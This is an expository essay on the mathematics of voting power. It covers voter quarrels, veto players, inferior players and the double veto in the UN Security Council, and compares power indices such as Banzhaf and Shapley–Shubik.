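*The number and probability of canalizing functions* uses XOR as its example of a function that no single input can fix. A landing light with a switch at each end of the stairs works the same way. Flipping either switch always changes the light, but neither switch has a position that guarantees the light is on. A voter can likewise be able to change the outcome in every situation without ever being able to force it.

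Groups can force outcomes too. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (2025) calls a function k-set canalizing if some k inputs, set to suitable values, fix the output. In a three-member committee that decides by majority, no single vote does this, but two matching votes do. For monotone rules, such a group is either a winning coalition voting yes or a blocking coalition voting no. With two or more voters, the only functions that n − 1 inputs can never fix are the XOR of all n votes and its opposite, where the outcome stays open until the last vote is known.

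### When two voters refuse to vote yes together

Rushdi and Rushdi show how to write such a refusal as a Boolean function. Their first example is the committee of three that decides by majority, with voters 1 and 2 unwilling to be in the same coalition. They split the rule according to the votes of these two. If both say no, the proposal fails. If only one says yes, it passes exactly when voter 3 says yes. If both say yes, it used to pass, and this result is now changed to a fail. The new rule is

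r = x3 AND (x1 XOR x2).

The winning coalitions are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Voter 3 is in both and so gains a veto. Voters 1 and 2 have no veto, because either can replace the other. If all three vote yes, the proposal fails.

Rushdi and Rushdi measure how much each voter gains or loses with the *Banzhaf count*, the number of winning coalitions in which a voter is critical. Before the ban, each voter's count is 2. Afterwards, voter 1 is critical only in {1, 3}, voter 2 only in {2, 3}, and voter 3 in both, so the counts are 1, 1 and 2. The rule [50; 49, 49, 1] is the same as the committee of three, so if the two large parties refuse to join the same coalition, the party with one vote is twice as powerful as either of them by this count.

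The effect on everyone else depends on whether the two quarrelling voters could have passed a proposal by themselves. If they could, nobody else was critical when both voted yes, so the ban does not reduce the others' power. If they could not, other voters may have been critical in coalitions that included both, and those coalitions no longer win. Under a rule requiring five yes votes out of eight, Rushdi and Rushdi find that the ban lowers the number of coalitions in which each quarrelling voter is critical from 35 to 15, and the number for each of the other six voters from 35 to 25.

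### Which swings count as power?

The Banzhaf counts of 1, 1 and 2 leave out cases where a voter decides the outcome by defeating the proposal with a yes vote. Suppose that voters 2 and 3 have both voted yes under the new rule. The proposal then passes if voter 1 votes no and fails if voter 1 votes yes. The Boolean derivative includes this case because it equals 1 wherever changing a vote changes the outcome. The derivative for voter 1 is x3, so it equals 1 in two of the four ways the others can vote. Counting swings in both directions gives 2, 2 and 2, the same as before the ban.

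A third option, in *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces*, is to write the Banzhaf index as a sum that adds 1 for each ordinary swing and subtracts 1 for each reverse swing. The two kinds of swing cancel for voters 1 and 2, so the three voters score 0, 0 and 2 before scaling. A score of zero here does not mean that the voter is a dummy.

The index can be negative. If the winning coalitions are {1}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, voter 2 has one reverse swing and no ordinary one. The paper states that, for all Boolean games, the index is never negative and is zero for any voter who is in no minimal winning coalition. Voter 2 is a counterexample to both claims.

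The choice between the one-way and two-way counts depends on whether the forbidden vote pattern can occur. Rushdi and Rushdi treat it as impossible and record it as a fail only for mathematical convenience. This makes the one-way count reasonable, because a yes from voter 1 can defeat a proposal only by creating that pattern.

Removing the forbidden patterns confirms this. Voters 1 and 2 both vote yes in two of the committee's eight patterns. In the remaining six, voter 1 can change the outcome without creating a forbidden pattern in two, and voter 3 can do so in four, so the ratio is again one to two. Voter 3's count stays at 2, but the ban raises the share of possible patterns in which voter 3 can change the outcome from a half to two-thirds.

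Abizadeh and Vetta instead treat a quarrel as a change in the voting rule. In their model, people first vote, and those on the same side must then present their votes together to an official who counts them. Two voters may both vote yes and then quarrel at the second stage, so every vote pattern can occur. Abizadeh and Vetta use the two-way count, which treats a voter as decisive whenever that voter could have changed the result, even when the vote disagrees with the outcome. Ebadi and Klemm's measure of an input's "activity", the chance that flipping the input flips the output, also counts flips in both directions.

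The choice of which yes votes to count can change which voter appears most powerful. Rushdi and Rushdi study the five parties in the Scottish Parliament of 2007, [65; 47, 46, 17, 16, 2], leaving out an independent member. If the two largest parties refuse to cooperate, the number of times each party's yes vote turns a loss into a win goes from 9, 7, 5, 3 and 3 to 4, 3, 5, 3 and 3, so the third party has the highest count. Also counting the times a yes vote turns a win into a loss gives 7, 7, 5, 3 and 3, with the two largest parties still ahead.

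For political quarrels, the one-way count seems more accurate, because parties that refuse to work together usually can't kill a bill by voting for it. But if the written rule itself defeated any proposal that both parties supported, a party could kill a bill by voting yes. Suppose voter 1 is a dictator and voter 2 is a dummy, and the rule is changed so that a proposal fails if both vote yes. The rule becomes x1 AND NOT x2. Voter 2's one-way count stays at zero, even though voter 2 can now stop anything that voter 1 supports.

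Abizadeh and Vetta use a version of this example, with a second dummy, to argue against the idea that a good measure of power should never rise for voters who quarrel. The quarrel gives the former dummy influence over the result, so any measure that assigns zero to dummies and only to dummies must rise for that voter. They prove that the same problem affects every kind of quarrel that can make a monotone rule non-monotone.

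### Milder quarrels

In Abizadeh and Vetta's classification, the ban is the most destructive kind of quarrel, called "cataclysmic" because two quarrelling supporters make everyone else on their side ineffective too. For example, if a single yes is normally enough to pass a proposal, the ban makes a unanimous yes fail, although any non-empty group without voter 1 can still pass it.

In a "weak" quarrel, the two voters merely cannot work with each other. A coalition containing both wins if and only if it would win after dropping one of them. If voters 1 and 2 have a weak quarrel, the committee of three has the rule x3(x1 OR x2). Voter 3 gains a veto, as under the ban, but a unanimous yes now passes. The rule is monotone, so there is no dispute about which swings to count. Voters 1, 2 and 3 have 1, 1 and 3 swings.

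In this version, a quarrel weakens two voters only when both vote yes. Abizadeh and Vetta argue that it should also weaken them when both vote no. In their symmetric weak quarrel, a proposal that both oppose passes if it would have passed with either one of them in favour. In the committee of three, voter 3 can now pass a proposal alone, because {1, 3} and {2, 3} both won before. The rule becomes f = x3, which makes voter 3 a dictator and the other two dummies.

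The same happens to any two interchangeable voters. If exactly one of them votes yes, the result is the same whichever one it is. The quarrel also gives that result when both vote yes or both vote no, so neither vote affects the result. Of the twelve types of quarrel that Abizadeh and Vetta classify, only the symmetric weak ones treat both sides alike and always leave a monotone rule monotone. Abizadeh and Vetta prove that such a quarrel never raises the Banzhaf measure of either quarrelling voter.

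### Quarrels in the Security Council

Suppose that two permanent members never both vote yes on a substantive matter. Every winning coalition contains all five permanent members, so no substantive proposal can pass. The rule is f = 0, and all fifteen members are dummies. A weak quarrel has the same result, since a coalition without both of them loses. Procedural decisions could still pass, since they do not need any permanent member's vote.

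A ban on two non-permanent members, N1 and N2, does much less damage. The rule stays the same except that a proposal fails if both vote yes.

N1 is critical when the permanent members all vote yes, N2 votes no and exactly three of the other eight non-permanent members vote yes. There are 56 ways to choose those three, compared with 84 ways to choose three from nine before the ban. Another non-permanent member, such as N3, is critical in 77 patterns. If N1 and N2 both vote no, exactly three of the remaining seven must vote yes, which gives 35 patterns. If only one of the pair votes yes, exactly two of the seven must, which gives 21 patterns if it is N1 and 21 if it is N2.

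A permanent member is critical in every winning coalition. The ban reduces the number of winning coalitions from 848 to 601 by removing the 247 in which N1 and N2 both vote yes with at least two of the other eight nonpermanent members. The table compares these results with those for the milder quarrels.

| Situation | Each permanent member | N1 and N2, each | Each other non-permanent member |
|---|---|---|---|
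| No quarrel | 848 | 84 | 84 |
| Ban, one-way count | 601 | 56 | 77 |
| Ban, two-way count | 601 | 275 | 77 |
| Weak quarrel over yes votes | 820 | 56 | 98 |
| Symmetric weak quarrel | 876 | 0 | 84 |

The two-way count more than triples for the quarrelling members. In 219 patterns, N2 votes yes and the proposal has enough support without N1, so a yes from N1 defeats it. Nothing in the Charter lets a member defeat a proposal by supporting it, so a ban of this kind can only describe how two governments behave. The one-way count therefore suits the Council better.

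On that reading, the one-way counts overstate the losses, because the ban also removes a quarter of the possible vote patterns. A permanent member can change the outcome in about 4.9% of the remaining patterns, down from 5.2% before the ban. For N1 and N2, the share falls from 0.51% to 0.46%. Their refusal to vote yes together raises the share for each of the other eight non-permanent members to 0.63%.

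Under the symmetric weak quarrel, N1 and N2 become dummies and together always count as one yes vote. The permanent members then need only three of the other eight non-permanent members, so their count is higher than it is without a quarrel.

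## Which Security Council members are veto players, dummies or dictators?

Unless some members refuse to vote yes together, an extra yes vote never defeats a draft resolution in the Security Council. The yes-or-no rule is therefore monotone, and the competing definitions of each status agree. For substantive matters the rule is

f = P1P2P3P4P5 AND (at least 4 of N1 to N10).

Swapping two members of the same kind doesn't change f, so we only need to work out the restrictions for P1 and N1. In the table, P stands for the product P1P2P3P4P5.

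| Member | Rule if the member says yes (g) | Rule if the member says no (h) | Boolean derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | P2P3P4P5 AND (at least 4 of N1 to N10) | 0 | P2P3P4P5 AND (at least 4 of N1 to N10) |
| N1 | P AND (at least 3 of N2 to N10) | P AND (at least 4 of N2 to N10) | P AND (exactly 3 of N2 to N10) |

### Five vetoes, no dummies and no dictator

If any permanent member votes no, the draft fails whatever the other fourteen members do, so each permanent member is a veto player. No permanent member is a passer, because any of the other four can veto a draft it supports.

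N1, a non-permanent member, is not a dummy, because its vote can change the result. Suppose the five permanent members and N2, N3 and N4 vote yes and everyone else votes no. The draft has eight votes and fails. If N1 also votes yes, the draft has nine votes and passes. N1 has no veto either, because the five permanent members and N2 to N5 can pass a draft without it. Rushdi and Rushdi call the non-permanent members "almost dummies" because their votes so rarely matter, but a member whose vote matters in even one case is not a dummy.

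No member is a dictator, because a dictator would be the only veto player and the Council has five. No member is a passer either, because a resolution needs nine votes and each member has one.

The five permanent members are not an oligarchy either, because an oligarchy can pass proposals by itself and the five have only five of the nine votes needed. The overlap test gives the same answer. The five win with N1 to N4 and also with N5 to N8, but the only members in both coalitions are the five, who lose on their own.

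In a sense, the Council's rule is made up of oligarchies. Abe notes that any monotone rule is an OR of oligarchies, also called "unanimity games", with one for each minimal winning coalition. The Council's rule has 210 such coalitions.

A winning coalition consists of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten non-permanent members. There are 1,024 possible sets of non-permanent members, of which 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 have three members or fewer. Each of the other 848 forms a winning coalition with the five permanent members, so 848 of the 32,768 vote patterns pass a draft and 31,920 do not.

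### Who can block

Any set of members that includes a permanent member can block a draft. A set without one can block only if it leaves at most three non-permanent members outside, so it needs seven of the ten. In algebra, the dual of the Council's rule is

f* = P1 OR P2 OR P3 OR P4 OR P5 OR (at least 7 of N1 to N10).

The minimal blocking coalitions are each of the five permanent members alone and each of the 120 possible groups of seven non-permanent members. Diplomats sometimes call such a group's blocking power the "collective veto" or the "sixth veto". This veto was harder to use in the eleven-member Council, where five of the six non-permanent members had to oppose a draft to block it, because a draft needed only two of their votes.

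If seven non-permanent members always voted the same way, the term "sixth veto" would be exact. A draft needs four non-permanent votes, and it would get at most three if the seven didn't support it. Their support would be more than enough to meet this requirement. If B stands for their shared vote, the rule would become P1P2P3P4P5B, which is an oligarchy with six votes, and the other three non-permanent members would be dummies.

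Blocking a resolution is much easier than passing one. The Council's voting rule is proper, because any two winning coalitions share the five permanent members. It is not strong, because if one permanent member opposes the other fourteen members, neither side can win.

### Why the weights are 7 and 1

The weighted form [39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] gives members of the same kind equal weights. Even if their weights could differ, any whole-number weights for this voting rule would give each permanent member at least 7.

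In any whole-number weights and quota that describe the rule, each non-permanent member weighs at least 1, because a voter with weight 0 would be a dummy. The five permanent members and any four non-permanent members win, so their combined weight reaches the quota. If the other six non-permanent members replace one permanent member, the coalition loses, so its weight is below the quota. The permanent member must therefore weigh more than those six combined, which means at least 7.

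The quota cannot be smaller than 39 either, because four permanent members and all ten non-permanent members weigh at least 4 × 7 + 10 = 38 and still lose. In the old Council, a weight of 5 was enough for a permanent member because a draft needed two non-permanent members, which left only four others.

More generally, a weighted rule always remains weighted when some of its voters are given vetoes, a fact Rushdi and Rushdi take from a textbook by Taylor and Pacelli. To prove it, one adds the same number M to the weight of each of the k voters receiving vetoes, and adds kM to the quota.

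If a coalition contains all k of these voters, its weight and the quota have both risen by kM, so it wins exactly when it won before. If it lacks at least one of them, its weight has risen by at most (k − 1)M, so it loses if M is larger than the amount by which its old weight exceeded the old quota. That amount has an upper limit, so a large enough M makes every such coalition lose.

The Council's rule without vetoes is [9; 1, ..., 1]. To give the five permanent members vetoes, we add M to each of their weights and 5M to the quota. Before this change, a coalition missing one of them has at most fourteen votes, five more than the quota, so M = 6 is enough. Each permanent member's weight rises from 1 to 7, and the quota rises from 9 to 9 + 30 = 39.

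This is a special property of vetoes. Requiring a proposal to satisfy two weighted rules at once often produces a rule without weights, as with the family that needs one parent and two children to agree. The theorem on exchanges that Freixas and colleagues restate explains the difference. A veto player belongs to every winning coalition, and no coalition can contain the same person twice, so the veto player is still in all of them after any exchange. The exchange could turn them all into losing coalitions only if it could do so under the original rule without vetoes, which is impossible because that rule has weights.

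### Ranking the members

Weights can mislead, so game theorists also compare voters directly. Voter a is *at least as desirable* as voter b if, whenever a coalition containing neither would win by adding b, it would also win by adding a. If b is not also at least as desirable as a, then a is strictly more desirable. The mathematician John Isbell used this relation in early work on simple games.

P1 is at least as desirable as N1, because a coalition without P1 never wins by adding N1. The reverse is false, because P2 to P5 and N2 to N5 win by adding P1 but not by adding N1. Each permanent member is therefore strictly more desirable than each non-permanent member, and the Council has exactly two ranks. Within each rank, only the number of yes votes matters. Zero to five permanent members and zero to ten non-permanent members can vote yes, which makes 66 combinations. A draft passes only in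 the seven combinations with all five permanent members and at least four non-permanent members.

Under every weighted rule, all voters can be ranked in this way, because a voter with more weight can always replace one with less in a winning group. Under some other rules, not all voters can be ranked. In the family, parent B and child D win if child C joins them but not if parent A does, while children D and E win if A joins them but not if C does, so A and C can't be ranked against each other. A rule can also rank all its voters without being weighted. Canada's amending procedure has two ranks, as the Council does, with Ontario and Quebec above the other eight provinces, but no set of weights describes it.

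### Inferior players

The ranking places the non-permanent members below the permanent ones but does not show how weak their position is. In *Inferior Players in Simple Games*, Napel and Widgrén (2001) propose a category between dummies and full players. A voter i is *inferior* if, for some other voter j, i is critical only in coalitions that contain j, while j is critical in at least one coalition without i. Roughly, i needs j's support to make a difference, but j can make a difference without i.

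They prove that this is equivalent to j being critical in every coalition where i is critical, and in at least one other. The main step is to show that if i is critical in a coalition S, then j is too. Suppose instead that S still won after j left. S loses without i, so it would also lose without both i and j. Then i would be critical in a coalition that lacks j, which the definition forbids.

Every dummy is inferior, because a dummy is never critical. The non-permanent member N1 is not a dummy, since it is critical in 84 coalitions, but it is inferior to every permanent member, since each of them is critical in those 84 coalitions and in 764 more. No permanent member is inferior to another, because all five are critical in the same 848 coalitions.

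The same reasoning applies to any rule with a veto player. A veto player is critical in every winning coalition, while each player without a veto is missing from at least one and is therefore inferior.

A voter is not inferior to another just because it ranks lower. In [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], voter 2 ranks below voter 1 but is not inferior to it, because voter 2 can win either with voter 1 or with voters 3 and 4. A voter can be inferior even when nobody has a veto. Nobody has one in this rule, but voter 4 is inferior to voter 2 because voter 4 is critical only when voters 2 and 3 also vote yes.

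The argument for treating inferior players as powerless is that another player can give them an ultimatum. *The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player* (Widgrén and Napel, 2002) illustrates this with a rule under which voter A needs the support of either B or C. Suppose a winning coalition has 100 dollars to share. A offers B almost nothing and threatens to turn to C if B refuses. B could propose that B and C hold out together, but C would do better by accepting A's offer, so A need not take that threat seriously. B can therefore end up with almost nothing, even though its vote can decide the outcome.

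In their 2001 paper, Napel and Widgrén conclude that a measure of power should assign zero to inferior players, as it does to dummies. They limit this conclusion to cases where voters can negotiate before voting and have a finite number of decisions to make. They name the Council's rotating members as a real example of inferior players. A permanent member that needs four votes from the ten rotating members can do without any one of them.

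One objection relies on Machover's distinction, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, between influence over whether a proposal passes and the share a voter can expect of a prize that only the winners divide. Bargaining affects the share of a prize, but it has no role in the account of influence, where each voter judges a proposal on its merits and might even vote in secret. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, argue that Council decisions are not prizes for the winning side, because they can help or harm every member however it voted. If so, there is no prize for the ultimatum to divide, and N1's ability to turn eight votes into nine remains real influence.

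Widgrén and Napel weaken the ultimatum in their later paper, where policies lie on a line and one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Voters now care about the policy itself, so a voter who prefers the status quo can credibly refuse.

Suppose that the status quo is 0 and that a sponsor backed by all five permanent members wants a resolution at 10. A non-permanent member whose ideal point is 3 prefers the status quo to anything beyond 6. If only three other non-permanent members are keener on change, the sponsor needs this member's vote and must settle for 6. Threatening to seek another vote wouldn't help, because the remaining six members would be even harder to persuade. The member is inferior by the formal definition but has moved the resolution from 10 to 6.

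Inferior players can also escape their position by acting together. In the example with A, B and C, Napel and Widgrén observe that nobody is inferior if B and C form a bloc, since A and the bloc then need each other equally. The equivalent in the Council is seven non-permanent members who always vote alike. Such a bloc has to survive attempts to split it. Sethi and Verriest find in *Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining* that a single veto player in repeated bargaining can sometimes gain by giving the others more say over proposals, because this breaks up their cooperation.

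"Inferior" therefore seems a good description of non-permanent members' position when votes are for sale and the buyer can choose among sellers, but it understates their ability to change the Council's decisions.

### Procedural decisions

These differences disappear when the Council votes on procedure, where any nine votes are enough. Any fourteen members can pass a proposal without the fifteenth, so nobody has a veto. Each member's vote decides the result when exactly eight others vote yes, so nobody is a dummy, and one vote is never enough, so nobody is a dictator. All fifteen members have the same rank, and none is inferior. Any seven members can block a proposal.

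Procedural matters have 5,005 minimal winning coalitions and 9,949 winning coalitions in all, compared with 210 and 848 for substantive matters. Whether a draft is classified as procedural or substantive therefore changes the result in 9,949 − 848 = 9,101 voting patterns. In each of them, at least one permanent member opposes the draft and has a reason to argue that it is substantive.

### The double veto

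The Charter does not settle who decides whether a matter is procedural. Lawyers call this the "preliminary question", and the Council can vote on it like anything else. The difficulty is to choose the rule for that vote. Let Q be the members' votes on the preliminary question and D their votes on the draft itself. Write f for the substantive rule, r for the procedural rule, and t for whichever rule decides the preliminary question. The draft passes when

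f(D) OR (t(Q) AND r(D))

equals 1. It either has enough votes to pass as a substantive matter, or the Council has classed it as procedural and it has nine votes.

If t is the procedural rule, nine members can take away the veto on any subject by voting to call it procedural and then voting for the draft. If t is the substantive rule, a permanent member can vote no on the preliminary question, which makes the matter substantive, and then vote no on the draft. This *double veto* lets each permanent member extend the veto to any decision on which the Council votes on the preliminary question. If members vote the same way both times, the whole procedure reduces to r in the first case and to f in the second, so the choice of t in effect decides which rule governs disputed matters.

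China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the 1945 San Francisco conference, where delegates completed the Charter. They declared that the Council should decide the preliminary question of whether a matter is procedural with the concurring votes of the permanent members, as it does for substantive matters. They thought important disputes over this question were unlikely to arise.

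A dispute over whether a decision was procedural arose in May 1948, after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union voted against treating a proposal for a sub-committee to hear evidence as procedural, and then vetoed the proposal. That year a United Nations sub-committee tried to reduce such disputes. It reviewed 98 decisions that the Council had taken or might take, and identified those it considered procedural. It also listed decisions that any seven Council members, the number then required, should be able to take whether they were procedural or not.

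The Council later found a way around the double veto. In September 1950 it considered inviting a representative of the People's Republic of China to its debate on Formosa (Taiwan). The Nationalist Chinese delegate voted against treating the invitation as procedural and claimed that this was a veto. The Council's president ruled that the matter was procedural anyway. Such a ruling stands unless the Council overrules it, so a permanent member cannot overturn it alone.

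In 1959, the Soviet Union voted against sending a sub-committee to Laos, but its vote again did not count as a veto. The proposal resembled the one the Soviet Union had blocked with a double veto in 1948.

Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Eight points on 'preliminary question' or 'double veto'*, nonetheless consider it firmly established that a permanent member can veto the preliminary question if the Council votes on it. The cases of 1950 and 1959 suggest that a permanent member can do so only when the president and most members accept it. Sievers and Daws add that a double veto can never keep a subject off a meeting's agenda.

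The Council can vote on the preliminary question before or after it votes on a draft, and waiting may make the question unnecessary. According to Sievers and Daws, members had tacitly agreed on how to classify every draft resolution since 1959.

In August 2020, the United States was trying to restore UN sanctions on Iran through a "snapback" mechanism in a 2015 resolution. Opponents argued that the United States no longer had the standing to use it. Sievers and Daws explained at the time that if a member proposed a resolution saying so and presented it as procedural, the United States could challenge that label, veto the decision to treat the draft as procedural, and then veto the draft itself.

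## How much voting power does a veto give?

Each permanent member of the Security Council ranks above each non-permanent member in voting power, but the ranking does not show by how much. Game theorists measure the difference with *power indices*, formulas that assign each voter a number based on the voting rule. For the Council's rule on substantive matters, one index gives a permanent member 2.5 times the power of a non-permanent member, and another gives it 105 times as much. The indices all start from the same 848 winning coalitions but differ in which ones they count and how much weight they give each.

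### How often one vote decides the outcome

Lionel Penrose proposed the first scientific measure of voting power in 1946, with the newly founded United Nations in mind. He reasoned that a more powerful voter gets the outcome it votes for more often. A dummy still agrees with the outcome half the time by luck, so Penrose's measure, in its final form, is twice the voter's success rate minus one. This gives 0 for a dummy and 1 for a dictator. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, point out that the measure also equals the chance that the voter is decisive, meaning able to reverse the outcome by switching sides. Both values are calculated as if every voter chose yes or no by tossing a fair coin.

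The other fourteen members can vote in 16,384 ways. As the last section showed, P1's vote changes the outcome in 848 of these (5.2%) and N1's in 84 (0.51%).

When a permanent member votes no, the proposal always fails, but when it votes yes, the proposal passes only 5.2% of the time. Overall, the outcome matches its vote 52.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a non-permanent member.

Felsenthal and Machover also explain the measure as the price of a vote. Suppose an outsider will gain £1 million if a resolution passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows the voting rule but nothing about the members' views. Control of one member's vote is then worth £1 million times that member's chance of being decisive, or about £52,000 for a permanent member and £5,100 for a non-permanent one.

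John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented much of this in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work. He cared only about how voters compare with one another, so the *Banzhaf index* divides each voter's count by the total for all voters. The Council's total is 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080, which gives each permanent member 16.7% and each non-permanent member 1.65%. Rushdi and Rushdi observe that the ten non-permanent members together have a count of 840, slightly less than the 848 of a single permanent member.

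Felsenthal and Machover warn that members' voting power cannot simply be added together, because the calculation assumes that voters act independently. If the five permanent members always voted together, their bloc would be decisive in 848 of the 1,024 ways the others can vote, or 82.8%. Their five separate chances of being decisive add up to only 25.9%.

### Preventing and initiating

In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed two variants that separate the power to block a proposal from the power to pass one. The *power to prevent* is the share of winning coalitions in which the voter is critical. The *power to initiate* is the share of failed vote patterns in which the voter could have passed the proposal by voting yes instead of no.

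Every winning coalition contains all five permanent members, so each of them is critical in all 848 and its power to prevent is 100%. A non-permanent member is critical in 84 of the 848, or 9.9%. The proposal fails in the other 31,920 vote patterns. A permanent member could make it pass by changing its vote in 848 of these, or 2.7%, and a non-permanent member could do so in 84, or 0.26%. Rushdi and Rushdi show that a voter's chance of being decisive is always the harmonic mean of these two percentages. For a permanent member, this is 2/(1/1 + 1/0.0266) = 0.052, as before.

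For comparison, procedural decisions have no veto and pass with any nine votes, so each member is decisive when exactly eight of the other fourteen vote yes. This can happen in 3,003 ways.

| Measure | Any member, procedure | Permanent member, substance | Non-permanent member, substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being decisive | 18.3% | 5.2% | 0.51% |
| Power to prevent | 30.2% | 100% | 9.9% |
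| Power to initiate | 13.2% | 2.7% | 0.26% |

By Penrose's measure, which is based on how often a member's vote is decisive, a permanent member has more than three times as much influence on procedural questions, where any nine votes are enough, as on substantive ones, where all five permanent members have vetoes. Its own veto gives it the maximum power to prevent action, but the other four vetoes make it much harder for it to get anything passed.

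### Who completes the coalition?

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different approach in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. In their model, members join a proposal's supporters one at a time, in random order. The member who turns the supporters into a winning coalition is *pivotal*. A member's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

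A non-permanent member is pivotal only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three other non-permanent ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three. The eight earlier members can arrive in 8! orders (8 × 7 × ... × 1) and the six later ones in 6! orders. The fifteen members have 15! possible orders in all, so the index is

84 × 8! × 6! / 15! = 4/2145,

or about 0.19%. Every order has exactly one pivotal member, so the indices of all fifteen add up to 1. The ten non-permanent members have 40/2145 between them, which leaves 2105/2145 for the permanent members. Each permanent member therefore has 421/2145, or 19.6%, which is 105.25 times a non-permanent member's share. *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) gets nearly the same figures and notes that the permanent members, a third of the Council, have about 98% of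 the power.

A shorter argument shows why the non-permanent members' share is so small. The pivotal member is the last permanent member or the fourth non-permanent member, whichever arrives later. The fourth non-permanent member arrives later exactly when all five permanent members are among the first eight arrivals. There are 3,003 ways to choose five of the fifteen places for the permanent members, and in 56 of them all five places are among the first eight. The non-permanent members' combined share is therefore 56/3,003, or about 1.9%.

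The Shapley–Shubik index measures only relative power, because its values always add up to 1. Felsenthal and Machover criticise it for this. In a committee of n members, it gives each member 1/n under both majority rule and unanimity, although a single vote decides the outcome much less often under unanimity.

### Fewer coalitions, or shared credit

Under the *Johnston index*, as *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) explains, each winning coalition with at least one critical member carries one unit of power, which its critical members share equally. In the Council, 210 winning coalitions have exactly four non-permanent members, so all nine members are critical and each gets 1/9. The other 638 have more than four, so only the five permanent members are critical and each gets 1/5. A permanent member's total is therefore 210/9 + 638/5 = 150.9. A non-permanent member is critical in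 84 coalitions, so its total is 84/9 = 9.3. Dividing these totals by the 848 winning coalitions gives 17.8% for each permanent member and 1.1% for each non-permanent member.

The *Public Good Index*, introduced by the economist Manfred Holler, uses only minimal winning coalitions. It counts how many of them contain each voter and divides by the sum of these counts over all voters. A permanent member is in all 210 of the Council's minimal winning coalitions and a non-permanent member is in 84, so their shares are 11.1% and 4.4%. The *Deegan–Packel index* uses the same coalitions but divides one unit equally among the members of each. Abe derives its Council values as 1/9 and 4/90, the same 11.1% and 4.4%. The two indices agree here because all 210 coalitions have nine members. The *Felsenthal index*, described by Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues, uses only the smallest winning coalitions, which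 here are the same 210, so it gives the same values.

The argument for ignoring larger coalitions is that nobody would recruit members who are not needed. This makes most sense when a coalition divides a prize among its members, but ignoring larger coalitions can give odd results. Under [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the voter with 20 votes is in two minimal winning coalitions, while each voter with 15 is in three. The Public Good Index therefore gives the voter with 20 less power than each voter with 15, even though the voter with 20 can replace any of them in a winning coalition.

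Napel and Widgrén's Strict Power Index starts from the Banzhaf count but gives inferior players zero. Each permanent member keeps its count of 848, which is now a fifth of the total, and each non-permanent member gets zero.

| Measure | Each permanent member | Each non-permanent member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Good, Deegan–Packel and Felsenthal indices | 11.1% | 4.4% | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf index | 16.7% | 1.65% | 10.1 |
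| Chance of being decisive | 5.2% | 0.51% | 10.1 |
| Power to prevent | 100% | 9.9% | 10.1 |
| Power to initiate | 2.7% | 0.26% | 10.1 |
| Johnston index | 17.8% | 1.1% | 16.2 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 19.6% | 0.19% | 105.25 |
| Strict Power Index (as a share) | 20% | 0 | none |

Four rows have the same ratio because they divide the same two counts, 848 and 84, by different totals.

Most of the remaining variation comes from how the indices treat winning coalitions of more than nine members. A non-permanent member is critical only in winning coalitions of exactly nine, while a permanent member is critical in every winning coalition. The Public Good Index ignores the larger coalitions, so the ratio of a permanent member's power to a non-permanent member's is 210 to 84. The Banzhaf index counts all winning coalitions equally, which makes the ratio 848 to 84. The Johnston index raises it further,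 because only the five permanent members share the credit for a larger coalition, whereas all nine members share it in a coalition of nine.

The Shapley–Shubik index gives large winning coalitions far more weight than small ones. A winning coalition with s members adds (s − 1)!(15 − s)!/15! to the index of each critical member. This is 1/45,045 for a coalition of nine and 1/15 for the coalition of all fifteen, 3,003 times as much. That one coalition therefore accounts for about a third of a permanent member's index of 19.6%, and coalitions of thirteen or more together account for three-quarters of it.

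Abe points out that critics of a voting rule have an incentive to quote the index that makes power look most concentrated, while its defenders have an incentive to quote the one that makes power look least concentrated.

### What a status fixes

A dummy gets zero under every measure in the table, because a dummy is never critical and belongs to no minimal winning coalition. A dictator gets the maximum, because a dictator is critical in every winning coalition, is always pivotal and forms the only minimal winning coalition. The Strict Power Index and the Felsenthal index can also give zero to some voters who are not dummies. If the minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4}, voters 3 and 4 get zero under the Felsenthal index, although their votes can decide the outcome.

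A veto determines a voter's power to prevent action, but not their power to initiate it. The power to prevent is 1 exactly when the voter has a veto, because veto players, and only they, are critical in every winning coalition. The power to initiate is 1 exactly when the voter is a passer, because every losing coalition without a passer would win if the passer joined it. Coleman's two measures therefore test separately for the two properties that together make a voter a dictator.

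A veto player's chance of being decisive is always twice the adoption probability, which is the share of vote patterns that pass. In the Council, the adoption probability is 2.6%, so a permanent member's chance of being decisive is about 5.2%. If the Council required unanimity, all fifteen members would have a veto, but each would be decisive in only one of the 16,384 ways the other fourteen could vote. The chance rises towards 1 as a rule has fewer conditions besides the veto.

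The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices do not distinguish the power to block a resolution alone from the power to pass one alone. Kurz (2012), in *On the Inverse Power Index Problem*, notes that both indices give a rule and its dual the same values. If the Council used the dual of its present rule, any permanent member could pass a resolution alone, yet every member would have the same index values as now. Coleman's measures would change, because each member's power to prevent action and power to initiate it would swap values.

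### The least a veto should be worth

Felsenthal and Machover proposed a minimum share of power for veto players, called the *blocker's share* requirement. If some winning coalition has s members, a veto player should have at least 1/s of the total power. The smallest winning coalitions set the highest minimum. In the Council they have nine members, so each permanent member should have at least 1/9, or 11.1%. Every index that divides total power into shares meets this requirement, though the Public Good and Deegan–Packel indices give each permanent member exactly 1/9.

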